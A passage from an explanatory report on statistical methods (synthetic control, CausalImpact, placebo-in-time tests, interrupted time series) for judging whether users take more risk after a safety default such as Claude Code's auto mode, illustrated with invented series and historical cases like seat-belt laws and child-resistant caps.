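| CausalImpact | A trend and a seasonal pattern | Several years of data, or donors measured in different units | The model mistakes growth or noise for a season |

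*Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) allows a constant gap between the treated group and its synthetic control. It also lets weights be negative or add up to something other than one. The constant gap is useful when Enterprise is missing from the invented pool, because both remaining donors start higher than subscribers. After subtracting each donor's pre-launch gap with subscribers, the estimate is 0.625 points using the other agent product and 0.875 using the cloud platforms. Any weighted average of the two donors gives an estimate between those figures.

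The extra flexibility can improve the fit before treatment but make the synthetic control less accurate afterwards. In one simulated example, Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida found that allowing a constant gap reduced the typical error before treatment from 0.23 to 0.14 but raised it afterwards from 0.33 to 0.44. When they also removed the limits on the weights, the error before treatment fell to zero and the error afterwards rose to 0.54.

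*The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) starts with the standard weights and uses a statistical model to correct for any mismatch they leave. In the pool without Enterprise, the other agent product is 0.25 points too high before the launch. The cloud platforms were 1 point above that product before the launch and 0.75 points above it afterwards. If a gap below that product would shrink in the same proportion, the counterfactual should be 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19 points below the product's 14.25%, or about 14.06%. The effect is then about 0.56 points.

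This correction is equivalent to giving the other agent product a weight of 1.25 and the cloud platforms a weight of −0.25. It extends a line through the two donors to a point outside their range, and two donors are too few to check whether the relationship is linear. The method is safer with more donors and a small remaining mismatch.

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in the treated one. The synthetic version, which Spruk attributes to Arkhangelsky and colleagues, also weights the weeks before the launch so that they predict the donors' outcomes after it as well as possible. For Claude Code, this could reduce the influence of weeks before the March preview, when the product was quite different.

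The choice of weeks can change the estimate. Suppose the gap between subscribers and their synthetic control averaged zero over all 26 weeks, but was 0.3 points in the last six. Putting all the weight on those six weeks would lower the estimate from 0.775 to 0.475 points. The lower estimate would be better if subscribers had begun diverging from the donors before the launch, but worse if they had merely reacted early to the announcement, which is another reason to end the baseline on 6 August.

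CausalImpact is a software package for R based on a 2015 paper by Brodersen and colleagues. It uses a Bayesian structural time-series model, which in simplified form is

outcome = changing trend + season + (coefficients × donors) + noise.

The model estimates these parts from the data before the launch and predicts what would have happened without the launch. Its coefficients don't have to add up to one, so a donor can be useful even if it is measured on another scale, such as the number of sessions at a competitor. The usual settings also allow for some donors being irrelevant. The model produces a range of predicted paths, which the software uses to calculate a 95% credible interval. This interval contains the effect with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

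That condition is hard to meet here because 26 weeks of data can't show a yearly pattern. The donors can supply some of the missing information because they go through the same September, but then the result depends on them just as it does in a standard synthetic control. Contamination also remains a problem, since none of these methods can distinguish a change in a donor caused by the season from one caused by the launch.

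The standard version is a sensible main analysis for the full invented pool because it matches the subscribers' average without extrapolating. If Enterprise had to be left out, the version with a constant gap would be the simplest replacement.

### An AI writing tool on a petition site

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these methods to a real AI feature. In 2023, the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The full launch reached the United States, Britain and Canada on 2 October and Australia in December, so for eleven weeks the researchers could compare similar users who had different versions of the site.

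The researchers' main analysis was a difference-in-differences comparison with Australia. It covered about 279,000 petitions from the 65 weeks before the tool existed and the 11 weeks after the full launch. They left out the 26 weeks in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on some users, because they could not tell who had access.

| Measure | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
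|---|---|---|
| Median length | 53.6 words longer | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level | 1.49 school grades higher | 1.14 to 1.83 |
| Average similarity between petitions, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.056 higher | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 2.5 percentage points lower | 6.4 lower to 1.3 higher |

The changes in the text are large. The median petition grew by almost half, from 110 words. These changes are also largely mechanical, because the tool writes the text and the researchers estimate that it produced over half of the petitions in those weeks. The share of petitions with a comment depends on how people respond, so it is closer to a measure of offset, but the study can't distinguish a moderate fall in that share from no change.

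The synthetic control analysis compared each of the three treated countries with a weighted average of Australia, New Zealand and India. The researchers had excluded New Zealand and India from the main comparison because their pre-launch trends differed from those of the treated countries. A synthetic control can include such donors if the weighted average fits the treated country's pre-launch trend. The researchers report effects in the same direction as in the main comparison and of similar size. With only three donors, though, a placebo test across countries could not have given a *p*-value below 0.25.

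One study used CausalImpact to estimate a tool's effect on how many people wrote petitions, because that number was strongly seasonal and had followed different trends in different countries. The estimated effect was 354 fewer users, with a 95% credible interval from 2,167 fewer to 1,263 more. The interval includes zero, so the tool had no clear effect on participation.

The interrupted time series used the start of testing in April 2023 as the date of the change, not the full launch in October. From that point, petitions in the treated countries became longer and more complex at a faster rate, with less change in Australia. The trend in comments and signatures rose slightly in both groups.

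The methods all show that the tool changed the text, with no clear improvement in the response to it. These results are not independent, because every method uses the same petitions from the treated countries, and Australia appears in both the main comparison and the synthetic control. Any reasonable method would also probably detect an increase of nearly 50% in length, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well they would detect a rise of 0.775 points in production access.

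The researchers also followed 4,611 people who wrote at least two petitions, to check whether a change in who used the site could explain the results. Among those who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the second was 39% longer. The increase was only 6% to 7% among people who had the tool both times or neither time, so new users can't explain the longer texts.

The results for comments are less clear. Among people who got the tool between their first and second petitions, the share of petitions with a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, and the odds of getting one fell by 25%. But the odds fell by 34% among people who had the tool for both petitions, so its arrival can't be the only reason that second petitions were less likely to get a comment.

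Change.org could probably have answered the question more directly. It ran A/B tests from April to September, and such tests normally assign users to versions at random. If these did, the company had a real control group for six months and could identify the users in it from its records.

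## Checks to run before believing an estimate

The estimated effect in the invented series ranges from 0.56 to 1.475 points, depending on the method. Five checks can show whether an estimate is credible. Their order matters because an analyst who has already seen the result will be tempted to choose tests that it passes. The analyst therefore writes a plan before the launch, tests the model on pre-launch data, and only then looks at the post-launch data.

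### Write down the plan and the offset that matters

The plan should name the measures, the expected shape of the effect, the transition window, the donors and the smallest offset that would change a decision.

Suppose a firm would reconsider the new default if offset cancelled a third of the safeguard's expected benefit, and that dangerous attempts rise in proportion to the share of sessions with production access. The earlier formula then gives

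(*r* − 1) × *c* / (*p* − *c*) = 1/3.

For users like Anthropic's paid testers, attempts would have to rise to about 3.3 times their former number, an increase of about 29 percentage points from the 12.6% of sessions expected in the launch week. For reviewers who catch 80% of dangerous commands, with a classifier that misses 17%, a rise of only 6%, or about 0.74 percentage points, would be enough.

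The study may be too imprecise to detect the offset that matters. If the jump has a standard error of 0.52 points, the larger of the earlier figures for correlated weeks, a true jump of 0.74 points would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time. The firm should check the study's precision while it can still keep a control group.

Analysts can depart from a plan if they say so. Corpus and colleagues registered a plan with a comment within 30 days as the primary outcome, and they label their study of similarity between petitions as a later addition. Readers should be wary of a headline result for a measure that was not in the plan.

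### Hide the last eight weeks before the launch

The analyst fits the model to weeks 0 to 17 of the invented series and predicts weeks 18 to 25. With independent weekly scatter of 0.44 points, even a correct model would typically miss the eight-week average by 0.32 points. A miss of more than about 0.63 points should worry the analyst, because the model has to predict the real counterfactual 12 weeks ahead.

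A smaller miss is only mildly reassuring. In the earlier example of a gently curving trend, the curve would add 0.18 points to the miss, which most analysts would not notice.

*Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a study of web activity, uses a stricter rule. A check passes only if the whole 95% interval for the error lies within a tolerance fixed in advance, and fails only if the whole interval lies outside it. Anything else is inconclusive. If the tolerance here were 0.5 points, even a forecast with an average error of zero would be inconclusive, because its interval would run from −0.63 to 0.63. With 26 weeks of data, even a good model can't pass this check, though a bad one can still fail it.

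Cho (2026), in *Let Time Tell*, proposes a similar check for events that reach everyone at once. The check predicts each hidden period from all the periods before it, so each forecast covers only the next period. Cho says a model must pass this check, but that passing doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts over longer horizons, and warns that such checks "can only falsify". For example, Claude Code's raised usage limits stayed in place all summer, so a model could predict the hidden weeks well and still be wrong when the limits fell on 14 September.

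For Claude Code, the hidden weeks should run from 12 June to 6 August, to avoid the week of the announcement. If the forecasts hold until 23 July and then fall short, the release of Opus 5 on 24 July is a likely reason. An analyst who responds to a failure by trying new forecasting models until one fits needs a different block of weeks to test the final choice, because the hidden weeks were used to choose it.

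### Run the analysis on dates when nothing launched

A placebo test in time repeats the whole analysis with a false, earlier launch date for the safeguard. Cerqua (2026), in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*, stresses that each run should use only information that would have been available on the false date. For a synthetic control, that means recalculating the weights each time.

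The analyst needs a rule for which false dates are eligible, because without one it is too easy to leave out dates that give inconvenient results. A reasonable rule requires at least 8 weeks of data before the false date and 12 weeks after it, all before the real announcement. *Impact of Tobacco Advertising Restrictions in Switzerland* (2026) follows the same principle. It set false dates five, six and seven years before the real billboard bans, so that none of the false "after" periods contained a real ban.

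Under this rule, 39 weeks of earlier data give 20 false dates and 26 weeks give 7. The 19 full weeks between Claude Code's March preview and the August announcement give none. Shortening the period after each false date to 4 weeks would yield 8 false dates from those 19 weeks, but the check would then test only for a sudden jump.

If 3 of 20 false launch dates produce a jump at least as large as the real one, the real date doesn't stand out. Including the real date, 4 of 21 dates have a jump that large, which gives a *p*-value of 0.19. Chance or routine product releases could explain the result. The analyst should keep false dates that coincide with routine releases, because the real launch coincided with several too.

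Three large false jumps would also indicate a problem with the regression. In the invented series, independent weekly scatter should produce a false jump of 1.2 points only about once in 500 dates. If three occur in 20 dates, the series moves abruptly more often than independent scatter would explain, and the standard error of 0.30 is too small. CausalPy's *Placebo-in-time and falsification* compares the real effect with the spread of the false effects for this reason.

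The standard error of a jump rises from 0.30 to 0.42 when the baseline before the date is 8 weeks instead of 26, so false dates with shorter baselines produce large jumps more often. To make the comparison fair, the analyst should also estimate the real jump from 8 earlier weeks, or divide every jump by its own standard error.

Twenty dates a week apart are not 20 independent tests either, because neighbouring dates share 11 of their 12 later weeks. Only two of these 12-week periods fit in the 39-week record without overlapping. If the three large jumps fall on consecutive dates, they probably have one cause, which the log of product changes may identify. The same caution applies to *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan*, which combined seven false dates, one quarter apart, with six donors. These 13 placebos allow a *p*-value as low as 1/14, or 0.071, but they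 provide less evidence than 13 independent placebos would.

Running more simulations doesn't solve this. *Measuring voluntary responses in healthcare utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Taiwan, assigned each county a random false pandemic year between 2014 and 2019 and repeated this 1,000 times. The estimate passed convincingly, since the real falls in outpatient care were far outside the range of the false ones, but all 1,000 runs reused the same six years.

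*Interrupted Time Series Analysis Of Count Data With Nuisance Interruptions* (2026) suggests using a false date just before the launch for a different purpose, to detect people reacting early. For Claude Code, the analyst would set the false date at 7 August and look for a change in the seven days before the switch. With only one week of data, the analyst could detect only a change of more than about 0.9 points.

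### When users start their own clocks

Every test so far uses one date for everyone. Analysts can also use a separate start date for each user, such as their first session in auto mode, and compare behaviour before and after it. Users choose when that date falls, which seriously biases the comparison even though it seems more precise.

Suppose a developer spends two weeks in every eight on releases. Her sessions involve production access 30% of the time during those two weeks and 6% of the time during the other six, so her average is 12%. If she turns auto mode on at the start of a release, her rate over the next two weeks is 18 points above her average, even if auto mode changed nothing. If Anthropic picks the date instead, about a quarter of such developers are in the middle of a release both before and after the switch, so the group average stays at 12%.

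Iannelli and Ai measured this bias in a panel of consenting users in the United States and Britain, whose browsing, Google searches and AI use were recorded on the same clock. They asked how much searching rises in the 30 minutes after an answer from an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Their main analysis covers only the 4.5% of answers that had at least five page views in the half hour before them and no other AI answer in the hour before.

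For each answer, the researchers found moments when the same person had been browsing in a similar way, in the same month and part of the day, but had received no answer. They call these moments inert timestamps. Since the person received no answer then, any rise in searching afterwards must come from what they were already doing.

Compared with ordinary moments of the day, people searched 4.4 times as much after real answers and 3.6 times as much after inert timestamps. The share of the rise that inert timestamps reproduce is

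(3.6 − 1) / (4.4 − 1) ≈ 76%,

with a 95% interval from 64% to 88%. Using a control group of other people with similar activity over the past 30 days hardly helped, and the share was still 75%. A month's activity reveals little about whether someone is in the middle of planning a trip. A simple before-and-after comparison was misleading in the opposite direction. It suggested that AI answers cut searching by about half, because people had been searching even more just before they asked.

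Comparing each answer with moments of closely matching recent activity reduced the apparent effect from 2.87 extra searches an hour to 0.79. The smaller estimate is probably better, but the researchers don't claim that it is causal. In simulations with no true effect, matching still produced an apparent effect when the timing of answers depended strongly on activity left out of the matching, and a realistic placebo check was too imprecise to reveal the error. The researchers also show that the logs can be identical whether or not AI answers cause searches.

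People who turned auto mode on between March and August may have done so when they were busy, so an analyst should look for times when the same people were equally busy but didn't change mode, and report how much of the apparent effect appears then too. For the August switch, the analyst should count time from August 14 for every account in the study, regardless of when its owner next opened Claude Code, so that users' timing doesn't bias the estimate.

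### Test a measure the safeguard should leave alone

The checks with hidden weeks and false dates cover only the period before the launch. To look for a disturbance after it, the analyst needs a measure that the disturbance would change but the safeguard would not. If that measure jumps at the launch, something other than the safeguard may have affected the estimate.

*The use of controls in interrupted time series studies* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2018) gives a simplified example from Birmingham and the Black Country in England, where councils reduced street lighting from 2010. Researchers had feared more road casualties after dark, but a regression showed a fall. Daytime casualties on the same roads also fell, even though the lights are off by day, so changes to the roads or to police records are a more likely cause than the lighting. Comparing the area with a closely matched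 region did not reveal this problem, because those changes could be local.

For Claude Code, one candidate is the share of the same users' ordinary Claude chats that concern production systems. The return to work in September would probably raise this share, and a new model might too, but auto mode probably wouldn't, because ordinary chats have no commands to approve. This share can't be used to detect a fault in Claude Code's logs. To check for one, the analyst could use a measure from the same logs that auto mode is unlikely to affect, such as the share of sessions in which people work in Python.

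Suppose the chat measure rises 0.5 points above its projection. Subtracting that from the regression estimate of 1.475 leaves 0.975 points. This corrected estimate is valid only if shared events move both measures equally and the launch doesn't affect chat. The second assumption could fail if users moved production work from chat to Claude Code because of auto mode.

*Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (Rohde and Hazlett, 2023) proposes stating a range for each assumption. If shared events move write access between half and twice as much as they move chat, the launch effect is between 0.475 and 1.225 points. If the launch also lowered the chat measure by up to 0.1 points, the lower end falls to 0.275, before allowing for random error.

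### Vary the choices and report every result

The analyst then reruns the estimate with different transition windows, trend shapes and donors, using a list written before the launch. An effect that changes sign, or disappears when the analyst removes one donor, should cause concern. In the invented series, every version gives a positive effect, but the largest estimate is more than twice the smallest, so the results support a claim about the effect's direction much better than one about its size.

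Lopez Bernal and colleagues, in their paper on controls, recommend giving equal prominence to the analyses with and without a comparison group. If only the analysis without a comparison group shows an effect, something probably changed in both groups. If only the analysis with one shows an effect, the comparison group may have changed. If the two agree, the launch is a more likely cause.

### Repeat the prediction at later launches

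A stronger test uses the later switches to auto mode, such as those for cloud-platform, Enterprise and API customers in late September. If the new default caused the August rise in access, access should rise again when each group switches. A cause confined to mid-August would not produce these later rises.

The analyst should write down the predicted size before each date, allowing for people who already use auto mode. Suppose 20% of subscribers' sessions were in auto mode just before their switch, and 50% of Enterprise sessions were just before theirs. If the August effect was 0.775 points, the prediction for Enterprise is

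0.775 × 50/80 ≈ 0.48 points.

The later groups, however, had known of the change since August, and Anthropic had promised Enterprise administrators a further notice. The most willing customers may have switched early, and the rest may have prepared stricter rules, so a smaller rise in September would be only weak evidence against an effect in August. The September groups also count as one replication rather than three, because they switched within four days of one another.

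Change.org launched its AI writing tool later in Australia, which allows a similar check. Corpus and colleagues observed that petition trends ran parallel again once every country had the tool. A stricter test would be to predict in advance that Australian petitions would grow by about 54 words, the effect found elsewhere.

### What a null result leaves open

An analysis can miss a real offset. With a standard error of 0.52 points, the 95% interval extends about 1.0 point either side of the estimate, so if the estimated jump is 0.2 points, the true jump could plausibly be anywhere from −0.8 to 1.2 points.

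The upper end would mean about 9.5% more sessions with production access than expected. If dangerous attempts rose in proportion, they would offset about 1.4% of the expected benefit for users like the paid testers, but 54% for the careful reviewers described earlier. The null result is therefore reassuring about typical users, but the firm can learn very little from it about its most careful ones.

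An estimate rules out the 0.74-point jump that would matter for careful reviewers only if its whole interval lies below 0.74. With this standard error, the estimate would have to be lower than about −0.28. An estimate of zero would be enough only if the standard error were below about 0.38.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If a tenth of users raise their access by 5 points and the rest lower theirs by half a point, the average rises by only 0.05. The plan should therefore name any group the firm would worry about separately, such as people who work on production systems every day.

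### Which conclusion each pattern supports

| Pattern of results | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|
| The real jump exceeds nearly all the false ones, the unaffected measure stays flat, and estimates with and without comparison groups agree | The launch probably changed the measure; give a range for the size |
| The same, and the predicted change appears again at later launches | Much stronger evidence that the new default is the cause |
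| The same, but later groups show no change | The effect may be specific to the first group, or something else happened in August |
| The model badly misses the hidden weeks | Do not rely on the projection; use comparison groups if they pass their own checks |
| Three of 20 false dates give a jump as large as the real one | Chance or routine releases could explain the change |
| The unaffected measure also jumps | A shared event probably caused part or all of the change; report a range for the rest |
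| Only the analysis with comparison groups finds an effect | Check whether those groups changed before crediting the launch |
| The effect appears only when users start their own clocks | Users probably chose busy moments; do not credit the safeguard |
| No detected change, and the interval includes the offset that matters | The study cannot tell whether offset is a problem |
| No detected change, the whole interval lies below the offset that matters, and the other checks raise no concern | Offset of that size is unlikely for the users and measure studied |

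## How these methods have fared on earlier safety measures

Rules on car design, seat belts and medicine bottles applied to whole countries, so researchers estimating offset had no control group and had to work out what would have happened without the rules. They argued about the answers for years. Health researchers have since tested the interrupted time series by applying it to a programme whose effect they already knew from random assignment by lottery.

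### Car safety rules and the missing benefit

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required a series of safety features in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, they included seat belts for all occupants, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. The economist Sam Peltzman fitted a model to road deaths from the years before these rules, projected it forward and compared the projection with actual deaths after the rules.

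Peltzman was most confident in his result that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). His explanation was that drivers offset the safety gain by taking more risk, for example by driving faster, because a safer car makes a crash less harmful to them. He was more cautious about this explanation, and in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) he found the evidence consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

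This method estimates offset by subtracting the benefit that appeared from the benefit that the features should have brought, so any error in the projection goes straight into the estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the features would cut deaths by 20% if everyone drove as before, and that 50,000 people die in a year after the rules take effect.

| Projected deaths without the rules | Expected benefit | Actual benefit | Offset as share of expected benefit |
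|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| 55,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 | 55% |
| 62,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 0% |

Raising the projection by a tenth almost halves the offset, and raising it by a quarter removes it altogether. A model of road deaths could easily be wrong by that much after several years, because it has to allow for everything else that changes on the roads. *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler, 1993) lists speed limits and alcohol policies among the influences researchers had tested.

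Peltzman also compared deaths among car occupants with deaths among others. If drivers took more risks, more people outside the car should die, because features such as padded dashboards don't protect them. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved among occupants. Against this, Robertson cites several studies in which seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupants' deaths in crashes.

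Those findings don't contradict each other. Crash studies measure how well a car protects people in a crash, but not whether drivers crash more often. Anthropic's tests of the classifier likewise don't measure whether users take more risk.

Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, wrote that many researchers thought the standards had saved no lives and inferred that safer cars led to more dangerous driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data. The standards then appeared to have greatly reduced deaths, with little or no sign that riskier driving had offset the benefit. Because better data reversed the result, Peltzman's original estimate is a poor basis for a claim about drivers' behaviour.

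A firm could make the same mistake with an agent safeguard. If it recorded as many harmful incidents in the autumn as in the summer, it might conclude that users had become careless, when in fact the classifier was missing more than it had in tests. Delegation measures avoid this because they show directly whether users hand over riskier work.

The firm's task is harder in other ways. New cars replace old ones slowly, and a car's design stays the same for years, whereas Claude Code changes most working days. Drivers also could not remove the steering column, but a user can leave auto mode with one keystroke. This is another reason to follow every affected account, whichever mode it is in.

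### Britain's seat-belt law

On 31 January 1983, Britain began requiring drivers and front-seat passengers in cars and light vans to wear seat belts. The law would lapse after three years unless Parliament renewed it. In the January 1986 renewal debate, a transport minister told MPs that belt use had never exceeded 40% before the law and rose to around 95% at once (UK Parliament, *Seat Belts*). Interrupted time series work best when a change is this sudden.

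The government asked two statisticians at the London School of Economics, James Durbin and Andrew Harvey, for an independent analysis, which they developed into a journal article, *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (Harvey and Durbin, 1986). They fitted a structural time series model to monthly casualties and included a term for the law. Like CausalImpact, this kind of model lets the trend and seasonal pattern change over time.

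The seat-belt law offered a natural test of whether drivers offset its benefits by taking more risks, because it protected only people in the front seats. Any extra risk-taking would harm rear passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, who gained nothing from the belts. Blakemore's *Trial Goes Full Circle* quotes the statisticians' estimates for people killed or seriously injured. In the debate, Ivan Lawrence, an MP who opposed the law, gave figures for deaths alone and did not explain how far they allowed for trends.

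| Group | Killed or seriously injured (Durbin and Harvey) | Killed (Lawrence) |
|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | 23% fall | 18% fall |
| Rear-seat passengers | 3% rise | 27% rise |
| Pedestrians | 0.5% fall | At least 14% rise |
| Cyclists | 5% rise | More than 40% rise |

The changes for the three unprotected groups in the first column are not statistically significant, so there is no clear offset. The second column looks alarming, but Durbin and Harvey said they could not give "a completely satisfactory explanation" of why deaths and serious injuries had changed so differently in these groups.

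Deaths are counted accurately, but there are fewer of them than injuries, so chance affects the death count more. Injuries are badly recorded. Lawrence cited British Medical Association evidence that "serious" covered anything from a broken finger to total paralysis, and that 70% of cyclists' injuries went unreported. The geographer John Adams, the law's best-known critic, trusted the death counts, while the statisticians relied more on the injury counts.

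Scott and Willis (1985), in *Road Casualties in Great Britain During the First Year with Seat-Belt Legislation*, estimated that about 7,000 front-seat occupants of cars and vans had escaped death or serious injury in that year, including around 500 who would have died. The minister claimed a net annual saving of at least 200 deaths and 7,000 serious injuries, after allowing for changes among other road users. Subtracting one estimate from the other is not a sound way to measure how far added harm to other road users offset the savings, because the 200 was a minimum and the estimates come from different analyses. Even so, both sides of the debate could find support in these official numbers, since the subtraction gives an offset of 300 of the 500 saved lives, or 60%, but no offset for serious injuries.

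An evaluator of an agent safeguard will have a similar pair of measures: a few well-documented incidents and a very large number of noisy risk scores. The evaluator should specify in the plan, in advance, which measure will determine the conclusion.

### When the comparison group is also the victim

Rear passengers and pedestrians face the same weather, traffic and season as drivers, but they are a flawed comparison group because drivers who take more risk can injure them too. *Legislation for Seat Belt Use In Britain* uses them for comparison. Over the first five months, fatal and serious casualties fell by about 20% among front-seat occupants but rose among rear passengers, pedestrians and motorcyclists. The paper attributes that rise to the season and therefore calls the 20% conservative, but offset could also have caused it.

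Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group would normally have 1,000 casualties, and that after the law there are 800 in the front seats and 1,050 among the others. These counts fit two explanations. If the season caused the rise among the others, both groups would have had 1,050 without the law, and it prevented 250 casualties. If riskier driving caused the rise, the law prevented 200 casualties in the front seats and caused 50 among the others, a net saving of 150.

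Longer records support a seasonal explanation for the changes in casualties among other road users. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* reports that these changes were in line with normal seasonal and annual fluctuations, and Scott and Willis found no convincing evidence that drivers had become more dangerous to other road users. Rear-seat casualties are harder to interpret because passengers who disliked belts could avoid them by sitting in the back, which would raise casualties there without any change in driving.

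An agent safeguard also has bystanders, such as customers whose records are in a database the agent can reach. Harm to them is harder to use as a test of user risk-taking than harm to pedestrians was, because seat belts only added protection, whereas auto mode replaced the user's own review. For example, Claude can now edit most project files without asking, so a rise in damaging edits would be partly due to the loss of that review and would not show that users had become careless.

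### The drink-driving dispute

Britain also tightened its enforcement of drink-driving law in 1983, with a national campaign and a new breath-testing machine. Lawrence told MPs that this had led to 38,000 more breath tests and 23,000 more prosecutions, and complained that the government gave the seat-belt law credit for every life saved. He said the transport department had elsewhere claimed a 23% fall in deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., the main drink-driving hours, while driver deaths at other times fell by only 3%. This was his one good piece of evidence, because seat belts work equally well at any hour, so a fall concentrated at night points to enforcement.

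Comparing people in the same car suggests instead that seat belts protected drivers. Serious casualties fell by 23% among drivers but rose by 3% among rear passengers. Belts worn only in the front would produce that pattern. Drink-driving enforcement alone probably would not, because a sober driver makes everyone in the car safer.

Drink-driving enforcement could also have hidden an offset from riskier driving. If enforcement on its own would have cut casualties among rear passengers by 5%, the observed 3% rise would mean that something else, perhaps riskier driving, had raised them by about 8% (1.03/0.95 ≈ 1.08). The drink-driving campaign could therefore have made belts look more effective, and drivers more careful, than they were. The evidence that belts protected the people wearing them is strong, but whether those people drove less carefully remains uncertain.

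Opus 5 could hide offset in Claude Code in the same way, if it made fewer mistakes while users delegated riskier work.

MPs voted by a large majority to make the seat belt law permanent, but people can still argue about the numbers because the data are public. The statistics program R includes them, and R Documentation's *UKDriverDeaths* lists columns for rear-seat casualties, distance driven, petrol prices and the months when the law was in force. If a firm published a weekly index of delegation, outsiders could check its conclusions in the same way.

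American states later offered a better test because they passed seat belt laws at different times. Wagenaar, Maybee and Sullivan (1988), in *Mandatory Seat Belt Laws in Eight States*, studied monthly deaths from January 1976 to June 1986 in the first eight states with such laws, using rear-seat passengers and people outside cars for comparison. When a change follows the law in several states, a campaign against drunk driving in one of them can't easily explain it. The September switches to auto mode were too close together to offer much of this advantage.

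### Medicine caps and careless parents

In 1972, US regulators began requiring child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that the caps had lulled parents into carelessness. Parents may leave a bottle within reach because it is supposed to be childproof, or leave the cap off because it is awkward. They may also become careless with products that have no such cap.

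Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* reproduces that paper's conclusion. Aspirin poisonings among young children showed no shift from their earlier trend. Poisonings from painkillers rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children under five in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980. After allowing for higher sales, Viscusi attributed 47% of the rise, or about 0.19 poisonings per 1,000 children, to an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. He put the total at 3,500 poisonings a year.

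Other figures make the caps look successful.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* | Children swallowing baby aspirin, before the caps and two to three years after | 45% to 55% fall |
| The same study | Children swallowing other aspirin | 40% to 45% fall |
| The US public health agency CDC | Emergency visits per 1,000 children under five for products that had to have caps, 1973 to 1978 | From 5.7 to 3.4 |
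| CDC | The same for products without the requirement | From 1.8 to 1.9 |
| CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* | Children's deaths from aspirin and oral prescription medicines | About 700 lives saved since the early 1970s |

The first two rows can be consistent with Viscusi's finding on aspirin. He asked whether poisonings had fallen faster than before, while the packaging study compared their level before and after the caps. If poisonings had already been falling by 15% a year, they would have dropped by 48% in four years without the caps (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). That whole drop would count as an effect of the caps in a before-and-after comparison, but none of it would in a regression with a trend. The right answer depends on whether the earlier decline would have continued without the caps.

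The CDC's figures allow a rough check on the spillover. Emergency visits fell by 2.3 per 1,000 children for products with required caps and rose by 0.1 for the others. Even if careless parents caused that whole rise, it would offset only about 4% of the fall. But the figures begin a year after the first caps, so they don't show the earlier trend, and they cover a different mix of products from Viscusi's analgesics.

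The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency responsible for the rule, counted deaths instead of poisonings. A cap could save lives without preventing many poisonings if it slowed children down enough that they swallowed fewer tablets. CPSC staff adjusted for changes in medicine use and for the general fall in children's accidental deaths, whereas Viscusi compared poisonings with their earlier trend. The two estimates also cover different products. Given these differences, neither refutes the other.

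People who cited the work didn't always distinguish these outcomes. Wichita Liberty reported the 3,500 extra poisonings as 3,500 extra deaths. Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety* used the caps to argue that regulation may have increased deaths. Someone could just as easily misreport a rise in production access as a rise in deleted databases.

Viscusi was more careful than those who quoted him. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, he concedes that the effect of the caps cannot be separated from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. A rise that starts in the expected year and builds over the next eight could have many causes.

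If he was right about the spillover, products without caps would make a bad comparison group. Aspirin poisonings stayed on trend while analgesic poisonings rose by 0.19 per 1,000. Subtracting the analgesic change from the aspirin change would show a benefit of 0.19 per 1,000, when the caps would have caused harm of that size. An evaluator who used agents without a classifier as the comparison group could make the same error, and should therefore look at that group's own change as well as the difference.

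Safety caps were a nuisance, which gave parents a reason to leave them off. Auto mode differs because it reduces the permission prompts that annoyed Claude Code users, so some people who had been bypassing those prompts may switch to it.

### A lottery with a known answer

Arguments about cars and medicine caps are hard to settle because nobody knows the true effect. Researchers did know it in Oregon, because the state used a lottery to decide who could apply for Medicaid. In 2008, it drew 30,000 people from a waiting list of 90,000. Baicker and Svoronos used data on the 24,646 people on the list who lived around Portland to examine what an evaluator would have concluded without a control group (*Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design*, 2019).

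Comparing the 9,626 lottery winners with everyone else gives the reliable answer. Over about 19 months, winners each made 0.101 more emergency department visits, 10% above the others' average of 1.022. Baicker and Svoronos then applied segmented regression to the winners alone, using 72 two-week periods, 31 of them before the lottery. This method instead gave a statistically significant fall of 0.280 visits per person, or 27% of the others' average.

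They tried to repair the estimate in several ways and also made plain before-and-after comparisons.

| Version | Segmented regression | Plain before-and-after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | −0.280 | +0.037 |
| Allowing for flu | −0.291 | +0.037 |
| Modelling the sign-up period separately | −0.069 | +0.041 |
| Using each group's own notification date | −0.228 | +0.039 |
| True effect, from the lottery | +0.101 | +0.101 |

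All four regressions have the wrong sign. An analyst who ran them all might have been reassured by their matching signs. Varying the choices in a model can reveal a fragile result, but it can't reveal an error that all the versions share.

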